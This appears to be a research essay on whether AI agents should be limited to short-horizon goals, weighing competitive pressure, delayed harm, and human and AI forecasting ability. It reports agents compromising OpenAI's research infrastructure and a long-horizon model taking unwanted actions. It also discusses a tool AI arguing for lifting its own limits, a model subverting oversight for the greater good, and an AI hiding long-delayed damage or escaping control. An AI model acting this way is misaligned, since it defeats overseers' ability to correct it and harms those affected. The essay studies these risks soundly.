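Even if short-horizon agents are useful, a company that uses longer-horizon ones might do better. The original version of this argument is about agency rather than horizons. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern compares tool AIs, which only give people information or advice, with agent AIs, which act on their own, and he expects agent AIs to outcompete tool AIs.

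One argument against limiting the horizon is that waiting for people slows agents down. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it becomes faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes over each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. High-speed trading firms can't stay profitable with many people in that position, and without them, people struggle to intervene in time when something goes wrong.

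The same rule applies to a limit that requires people to check work in stages. Suppose a job has ten pieces and a person spends an hour checking each one. If an agent needs eight hours per piece, checking lengthens the job from 80 hours to 90. If a later agent needs six minutes per piece, checking lengthens it from one hour to 11. The checks take ten hours in both cases, but their share of the total time rises from about 11% to 91%. Checks that a program can do in seconds avoid most of this delay, so the pressure to relax the limit is greatest where the work needs human judgement.

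Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to investigate. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear, for example, often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. He also offers a simple proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool, since it can behave like a tool whenever acting doesn't help. A similar proof seems to work for horizons, because a long-term planner can always take on a short task.

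Gwern states that the proof requires an agent with enough data to learn when acting helps, and a horizon long enough to make exploring worthwhile. Suppose trying a new method takes five hours and has a one in five chance of saving an hour every week from then on. On average, it takes 25 weeks to recover the five hours, so an agent that looks only a month ahead will never try the method. This is a real drawback of a short horizon. But the proof compares the best possible agents, and developers have to work with the ones that training produces.

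*Tools want to become agents* describes another pressure to lift such limits. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan for using the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A company that restricted its AI to short-term advice could therefore get a well-argued recommendation from the AI to lift the restriction.

These arguments apply only partly to Barak and Edelman's proposal, because their short-term systems could act without a human in the loop. If Barak and Edelman are also right that longer horizons bring little extra benefit, a company that lifted the limit would gain little, and its competitors would face little pressure to do the same. Gwern's argument is about the benefits of acting, so it doesn't show how large the benefits of planning further ahead are.

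Developers are investing as if long-running agents will be valuable. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this kind of investment to users' demand for AIs that act on their own.

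Most of these targets concern task horizon, so they don't by themselves require agents with distant goals. Letting an automated researcher choose its own questions is a bigger step, because the researcher would need some view of what will matter later.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could solve difficult, open-ended problems but whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began to monitor whole runs, and then restored limited access. The company evidently thought long runs were worth keeping, at least with more supervision.

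When some models are restricted, developers can quickly move resources to others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A restriction on long-horizon agents might likewise shift computing power to whatever it didn't cover. However, this was one week at one company, and a regulator may want work to move to less dangerous models.

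The competition argument is strongest against a company that limits its own agents and hopes others will follow. It is weaker against a law that applies to everyone, such as the ban Cohen and colleagues propose. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them would always exist. The argument's strength also depends on who is harmed when agents fail. A firm has a reason to restrict an agent tightly if it could ruin the firm's own accounts, but much less reason if the damage would fall on other people ten years later.

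### Delayed harm

Limiting the horizon could also make agents careless about damage that appears later. Suppose an agent writing software can save two hours by skipping a security precaution, with a 5% chance of causing 1,000 hours of repairs a year later. The expected repair time is 50 hours. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day multiplies this by 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and counts it as 1.3 hours, so it skips the precaution to save two hours.

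The customer could insist on a security review before accepting the work, so that the agent would fail immediately for a flaw that would otherwise cause harm much later. This works for dangers that reviewers know to look for, but an agent that understood some other danger better than they did would have no reason to mention it.

Many agents can also each achieve a narrow goal and together produce a bad result. Gwern points to route-finding apps, which pick the best route for each driver but may worsen traffic across an area when thousands of people follow them. The apps' goals are narrow because they optimize for one driver at a time, not because they ignore the future. But thousands of agents that each worked only on today's task could similarly create problems for next year.

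Supporters of a limit can reply that avoiding delayed harm doesn't require a distant goal. A builder can refuse to use asbestos without any ambition for the neighbourhood's future. An agent could likewise reject actions with foreseeable bad effects and otherwise aim only at finishing the job. Designers would need a more careful limit than a low discount factor, which gives less weight to distant harms and benefits alike.

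Opponents would rather shape an agent's values and its respect for correction than limit its horizon. Anthropic comes close to this approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in unanticipated situations, but it keeps some firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very harmful. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the document.

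Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule could teach it a broader, unwanted lesson. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about people's needs. Limiting horizons could backfire in the same way, because a model trained to ignore whatever happens after it delivers its work might also learn to ignore the people that work affects. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

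According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. But Claude should not undermine human oversight to pursue what it thinks is best in the long run. Anthropic gives that restriction priority over acting ethically in general, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because training may have given Claude harmful values or mistaken beliefs.

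OpenAI relies more on instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company ranks its own rules above those of developers and users, and tells models to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It applies the same idea to agents in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it expects them to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their side effects.

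Irreversibility is a useful test because an overseer can often tell that an action is irreversible before anyone knows its consequences. Deleting the only copy of a file is risky whether someone needs it tomorrow or in ten years. But the test misses a skipped security precaution, which anyone could add later and looks harmless until an attacker arrives.

A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reports that several people he knows prefer OpenAI's approach. They think Anthropic is giving its models long-term goals, which could lead a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions would not have that reason to subvert control. Anthropic's priority on oversight is meant to prevent that conclusion, but it has to outweigh a model's other values when the model is most confident that they matter more.

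Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI published this version of its specification in October 2025, and in July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with many more restrictions. Because this happened in a research environment, it provides little evidence about how well the specification works in finished products. But a developer that relied on good values instead of a short horizon would have to check whether training had produced those values, which is no easier than checking how far ahead a model's goals reach.

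## How far ahead can human forecasters see?

If forecasts stop being useful beyond a few years, a ten-year goal is mostly guesswork, as Barak and Edelman suspect, and an overseer who approves a step for its distant effects is guessing too. Researchers have measured how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, mostly in politics, by asking people for probabilities and comparing them with what happened.

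### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability someone stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

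A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To be useful, she also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

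Her score means little without a baseline. Someone who forecasts 30% every day in this town would score 0.21 on average, so a forecaster who scores 0.15 has about 29% less error. Other common baselines are random guessing, predicting no change, and extending the recent trend. Random guessing is much easier to beat than a trend line, so the researcher's choice of baseline can make the forecast horizon look long or short.

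### Experts on politics and economics

Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of this kind in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the number as 28,000. The counts probably differ because most questions had three possible answers, and each needed its own probability.

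Typical questions, as Collins describes them in *Expert Political Judgment*, were whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Each expert answered questions about two countries in their own field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with educated outsiders.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. About 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not happen.

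People often cite the study as evidence that foresight runs out after about five years, and Tetlock himself has written that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked this claim for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tetlock's scores convert roughly as follows:

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
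|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The decline is small partly because these forecasters predicted little of the variation even a year or two ahead. Specialist knowledge barely helped. The study can't show how far ahead skill disappears, because very few forecasts of more than five years had reached their target dates by 2005.

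### The best forecasters, up to a year ahead

IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

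Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed over 150,000 forecasts made by 743 participants in the first two years of a forecasting project. The project randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams, which makes the results more convincing than if volunteers had chosen their own methods. Training in probability and working in a team both improved accuracy.

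Selecting good forecasters helped more than training them. Each year the project moved its top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Tetlock and his colleagues later put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25–40% and from training at 8–12%.

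The project also measured how accuracy changed with the time left before a question closed. Roughly 375 days out, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did 125 days out. In his *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock estimated that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead.

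So a better forecaster can have a forecast horizon several times as long as an average one's on the same questions. Muehlhauser thinks the results are compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy "fairly slowly" beyond a year, but the tournament didn't test that. In the same class, Tetlock said it was very hard for anyone to do much better than chance on five-year forecasts, and that those who did still failed to beat simple extrapolation.

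### Forecasts over 25 years

Some of Tetlock's early questions had much later deadlines. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

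| Subject and distance | Predict no change | Predict the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

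These are Brier scores. The base-rate column is a tough comparison because it uses the true frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

Experts on nuclear weapons halved the baseline's error at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power within that time, and 9% to cases where it didn't. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and by 25 years everyone was only slightly more accurate than the baseline.

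The nuclear experts only tied with the baseline at five years, when almost nothing had happened yet and predicting "no change" was nearly perfect. Their advantage appeared at longer horizons. A forecaster's lead over a simple rule can therefore grow for a while as the horizon lengthens, even though the forecasts become less accurate.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, takes an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks predictability depends on how regular the causes are. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs the technology and a government that thinks the bomb is worth the sanctions, and an expert can check for both. Borders change in many less regular ways. Treisman also suggests that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones.

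This is the best evidence that people can sometimes forecast decades ahead, but there isn't much of it. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the sample was small and the participants rushed. They also fitted curves to the scores and projected that soon after 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear experts would still beat that baseline at 100 years. These projections extend far beyond the data, and always saying 50% is a poor baseline for rare events.

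### Slow risks and sudden events

Tetlock and colleagues compare their forecasters to engineers assessing a house on a steep hill. The engineers can't predict the day it will slide, but they can use the slope, soil and foundations to estimate how quickly the risk builds up. If the risk is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of a slide within 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. That could be a good forecast even though it doesn't predict the year of the slide.

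Forecasts of a single sudden catastrophe are much harder to test. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no attack came, but they would have scored worse if one had. We can't tell from one outcome which group was closer to the true risk.

An overseer's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence about their judgement of rare disasters, because someone who always dismisses such dangers will seem accurate until one happens.

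### Why so few long forecasts have scores

A researcher who starts a study of ten-year forecasts today has to wait ten years for the results. Muehlhauser tried to avoid the wait by looking at old forecasts, but found most of them hard to learn from.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Others were precise, but the data to check them had disappeared or never existed. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed to be 50% sure or 90% sure. Forecasts also seldom came with a baseline for comparison or a plan to check them, so forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy.

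Even careful scoring can go wrong. Muehlhauser commissioned a study that scored more than 400 old forecasts, treating each as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that the deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

By 2019, Muehlhauser hadn't found any study that scored a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and avoided these problems. The nuclear and border forecasts have since filled a small part of the gap.

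Forecasters can go on disagreeing when there are no results to settle the question. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had superforecasters and specialists spend four months discussing threats to humanity, including AI. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. An overseer who consulted both groups would have to choose between them without a long-run track record to go on.

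### Where weather forecasts stop

Detailed weather forecasts fail after a while, even though the equations are well understood and forecasters get feedback every day. That makes weather a useful comparison for politics, where forecasters might just need better methods.

They fail because small errors grow. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C, and the error doubles every two days:

| Day | Error |
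|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1°C |
| 4 | 0.4°C |
| 8 | 1.6°C |
| 12 | 6.4°C |
| 14 | 12.8°C |

In reality, the error would probably level off before day 14, once the forecast was no better than a rule of thumb. Instruments ten times as accurate would delay that point by less than a week, because an initial error one-tenth the size needs only about 3.3 more doublings to reach the same level.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better instruments cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger features. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added seven days, the next three and a half, and so on, the total would never reach 14 days.

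The classical estimate is that day-to-day weather can be predicted about two weeks ahead at most. This limit comes from how the atmosphere behaves, so it would apply to machines as well as human forecasters.

Averages, such as climate averages, remain predictable for longer. If each day's temperature typically differs from the seasonal norm by 4°C, and the days vary independently, the 30-day average typically differs by only 4/√30, or about 0.7°C. Real warm and cold spells last several days, so the true figure is larger, but the highs and lows still partly cancel out. Slow changes in the oceans also let forecasters predict some shifts in rainfall and temperature months ahead.

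### What stays predictable

The same difference between details and averages appears in human affairs. Schoemaker and Tetlock's 2016 article, also called *Superforecasting*, points out that life insurers can set reliable premiums from mortality tables. If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying this year, an insurer can expect about 100 deaths, give or take 10 or so, without any idea who will die. This works only if the deaths are mostly independent, so an epidemic could ruin the forecast.

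Trends can last for decades when something constrains them. A 1980 forecast in Muehlhauser's review put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, which limited how wrong the forecast could be. But nobody in 1980 could have named the people who would be leading the world's countries in 2000.

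Constraints also help forecasters rule out many futures, even when they can't tell which of the rest will happen. A forecaster with no insight into a government's intentions still knows that it can't test a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which take years to produce.

Long-range forecasters do much worse on surprises. Tetlock describes how the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gathered leading thinkers in the 1960s to anticipate the future. They predicted permanent bases on the moon and a single cure for cancer, and missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Surprises like these can also break a trend or change a base rate, so even the predictable part of the future can be forecast only so far ahead.

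How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends on what they are forecasting. Details generally become unpredictable sooner than trends, base rates and constraints. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for plans that depend on details, and much weaker for plans that depend on something like the age of a population.

### Approving a plan for its long-run effects

Suppose an agent advises a group of hospitals to close two small maternity units and build a large one, and estimates that this will save £400 million over 20 years. An overseer has to decide whether to approve the plan.

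Some of the agent's claims are easier to assess than others. Nearly all the women who will be between 20 and 40 in 20 years have already been born, so the overseer can check the expected number of patients against population records, with some allowance for migration. Past hospital projects give a base rate for building costs and delays. But if the savings also depend on a rival hospital closing in the sixth year, or on a particular minister staying in office, the overseer has little reason to trust the £400 million figure. The total may look precise even when most of it comes from the least predictable claims.

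The overseer also has to predict what difference the plan would make, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Tetlock's studies mostly scored forecasts of events. To judge the hospital plan, the overseer must compare 20 years with the new unit against 20 years without it, and only one of those futures will happen. Tetlock found little agreement on such comparisons. When he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had never been president, their answers followed their politics so closely that he could have used the question to measure ideology.

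Experience won't quickly correct the overseer's mistakes either. Suppose the plans an overseer rates "70% likely" to succeed actually succeed 60% of the time. After 20 plans, the observed success rate could easily be 70% by luck, because the typical error with 20 results is about 11 percentage points. Reducing that error to five points takes around 100 results, and few people will see the outcomes of 100 twenty-year plans.

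Consulting more people would help somewhat. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If they all share a faulty assumption about the rival hospital, the average will be wrong too.

For distant scenarios, Tetlock suggests looking for early warning signs and updating them every year. The overseer could approve the design work first and ask the agent to state what should be true after one year and after two if its reasoning is right. Patient numbers, building costs and staff recruitment would give some evidence long before the 20 years were up. Keeping the two old units open until the new one had been shown to work would cost somewhat more, but a bad forecast then wouldn't leave the area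 without maternity care.

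## Could machines see further, and what would that change?

The overseer of the hospital plan could ask an AI forecaster whether the savings are realistic. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Nobody has shown that they are more accurate than people on questions that take years to resolve.

### Machines against superforecasters

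The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems and people on questions about real events. Half the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from "market questions", taken from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. Superforecasters still led in April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts their Brier score on market questions at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI.

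In July, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In its tests, it couldn't distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The comparison is indirect. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the scores are statistically adjusted for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, also complains that the human participants had to answer many questions in little time and without teams. The institute planned to run a new round with human forecasters in autumn 2026.

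Market questions have a further problem, because a forecaster can copy the market price. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that at least 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had done worse than the price the benchmark gave them. None had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. These two may therefore perform similarly on market questions partly because both stay near the price.

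On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth. Luck helps decide who wins a single contest, but taking three of the top five places is harder to attribute to luck. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI might not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

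### Accuracy further from the deadline

All the questions in that Metaculus Cup resolved by September. ForecastBench has questions about events from a week to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that most of those resolved so far are the shortest-term ones. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average wait between forecast and answer was 38 days. These results are good evidence of how well machines forecast a few months ahead, but very little evidence of how well they would forecast over ten years.

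Even over short periods, machines usually forecast less accurately the further ahead the event is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets and found that both generally improved as the event approached. Some models beat the market at longer range, but the market was more accurate close to the event because traders reacted faster to news.

The results for share prices are less clear. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two models trained for the task scored lower at long horizons than at short ones (43.7 against 49.3 for the smaller model, and 52.3 against 56.4 for the larger). GLM-5.3, without this training, scored 57.4 at long horizons and 48.9 at short ones. A model trained for the task can therefore forecast better than one without that training at short horizons, but worse at long ones.

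*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested AI agents on 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a forecast of 50%. This does not necessarily mean they forecast poorly, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave the likelier outcome a 75% chance would also do worse than a 50% forecast on a quarter of the questions.

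*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested language models' forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities and fight, to avoid a long wait for answers. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen up to 210 turns later. The game then continued and revealed the answers. On yes-or-no questions, nine models averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. At 150 and 210 turns, they did worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Their error on numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, grew almost fivefold.

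The game also exposed overconfidence. In one analysis, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. The models tested were not the strongest of late 2026, and Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so we can't infer from the scores how well today's best systems would forecast real politics. But the scores do show that a model can keep making confident forecasts well past the point where its forecasts are useful.

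### Weather beyond two weeks

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether machines can see further ahead than humans. Machine-learning weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving physics equations. On many common measures, they beat the best physics-based models at forecasts from a few days to two weeks ahead.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested whether such a model could also get past the classical two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For each forecast, they:

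1. started with a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at that time and ran GraphCast forward;
2. compared its forecast with the weather that had actually followed;
3. calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error;
4. made those changes and ran the model again, many times, matching two days of weather at first and then longer periods.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained at 33 days.

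Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments were also about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so a forecaster at the time could not have picked the right starting conditions from the many others that fitted the observations about as well. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that finding those conditions in real time is an unsolved problem.

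We also don't know whether the adjustments fixed errors in the starting conditions or compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone, adjusted GraphCast instead and got a similar improvement. So the long forecasts don't show that better measurements of the atmosphere would be enough to forecast that far ahead.

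*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Machine-learning weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described, apparently because their training data leaves out small, fast features of the weather. One version of Pangu-Weather forecasts in 24-hour steps and has useful skill for 9.3 days. A version that uses one-hour steps has more realistic error growth, but its skill lasts only 2.0 days.

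A model without that rapid error growth could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim point out that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model. They suspect that small errors affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. To settle this, researchers will have to choose the starting conditions before the weather happens.

Machines, like people, seem to forecast furthest ahead when they predict trends and averages instead of details. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Between two weeks and two months ahead, it was about as good as the leading physics-based system, and it did better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine ordinary AI weather models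 for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted away from realistic conditions or stopped following the seasonal cycle.

### If neither people nor AI can see far

How much it costs to limit AI agents to short-horizon goals depends on whether they could predict long-term outcomes better than people can. Suppose a city has to choose between a reservoir and a desalination plant, and the better choice will be worth £100 million more over 30 years. On their own, the city's planners would have a 55% chance of choosing correctly.

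If an AI were right 56% of the time, its extra foresight would be worth an average of £1 million to the city. Keeping AI away from 30-year goals would cost the city very little in this case. The limit would also protect the city from an overconfident agent that spent heavily based on a forecast that was mostly noise, and it would remove one reason for an agent to collect money and access.

Barak and Edelman's position is strongest in this situation. Rules against known hazards would address much of the objection about delayed harm. Cohen and colleagues' fears carry less weight here but still apply, because an attempt to escape control might take only months, and the best AI forecasters already rival the best human forecasters over that span.

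### If the AI sees further and can explain why

If the AI instead chose correctly 80% of the time and could give reasons that the planners could check, its foresight would be worth £25 million to the city. The planners could get most of this by checking the reasons and choosing the plan themselves, as in Barak and Edelman's adviser model. Limiting the AI's own goals would therefore cost the city little, but banning long-range AI advice could cost it the whole £25 million.

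The strongest position here is to let AI give long-range advice without giving it the long-range goal. Limiting the goal this way would protect the city from an agent that explained one plan and carried out another. MONA would also work better than usual, because the overseer could approve a step for reasons that someone had checked.

AI forecasters built on language models can state their reasoning, which Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers. But a persuasive explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its forecast. Specific claims are better evidence because a person can check them. For example, an agent from the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a question in a Metaculus contest, and anyone who reads Amharic could confirm the figures. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* argues that such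 reasons and models are often more valuable than the final probability.

Checking every claim behind a machine's forecast may take too long. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. If a forecast rests on 200 claims, ten of them false, a planner who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. But if a single false claim decides the result, her chance of finding it is 10%, so she needs to work out which claims matter most and check those first.

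### If the AI sees further and can't explain why

Suppose the AI is still right 80% of the time but can't give reasons that anyone can check. The planners can now gain the £25 million only by trusting it, so limiting the AI would cost them the full amount.

But the AI might also have a goal that conflicts with the city's, and use its foresight to choose a plan whose damage appears only after 15 years. If such an AI would cost the city £2.5 billion, trusting it pays on average only if the chance that it has such a goal is below

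25 / (25 + 2,500) ≈ 1%

The planners have no good way to show that the chance is that low, because the AI's first 30-year plan won't have a full result for 30 years. An AI that sees further can also find better plans, so a limit gives up more benefit. But going without a limit becomes riskier too, because the AI can find harmful plans that take longer to detect.

Cohen and colleagues have the strongest case, at least where the harm would be irreversible. A city can lift a limit later if someone finds a way to check the AI, but it may not be able to undo a disaster. Opponents' best argument is that any rival willing to trust its AI could gain an advantage. For small decisions that are easy to reverse, they may be right that the limit isn't worth the risk of falling behind.

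Being unable to explain why a model works is much less of a problem when its results arrive quickly. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, it is poorly understood why AI weather models are accurate, yet leading forecasting centres are starting to use them. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast every day can score about 365 of them in little more than a year. But a good average record can hide a weakness, and these models struggle to predict extremes unlike any in their training data.

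Researchers may also be able to explain an AI's forecasts later. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes an AI that corrects forecasts of a slow-moving tropical weather pattern, keeping them useful for two to eight days longer. The researchers examined how it worked and concluded that it had learned the real physics. They already knew a lot of the physics, though, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of politics to compare an AI's methods with.

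### Letting AI forecast while people decide

A natural compromise is to use AI for forecasts and leave decisions to people. Companies already sell AI forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the startup Mantic has worked for the British government and advises a large American company on how regulation might change. AI can also improve people's own forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites research in which language-model assistants improved people's forecasting accuracy by 23%.

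The human decision could become a formality. If the AI is right 80% of the time and planners are usually wrong when they overrule it, they will have good reason to stop. The AI may also influence which options they consider. Mantic's cofounder Toby Shevlane says the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future as well as answer them. But Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI wrote ambiguous questions and assumed the existence of data that wasn't there.

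A long-range forecaster is also hard to train. Developers can reward a model for accurate answers to questions that resolve in a month, or give it old data and ask about events that have since happened. But *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that habits learned on short-range questions may mislead on long-range ones. Suppose a law has a 10% chance of changing each year. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time over one year, but only about 12% of the time over 20 years. Training on one-year questions would reward this habit without showing how often it fails over longer periods.

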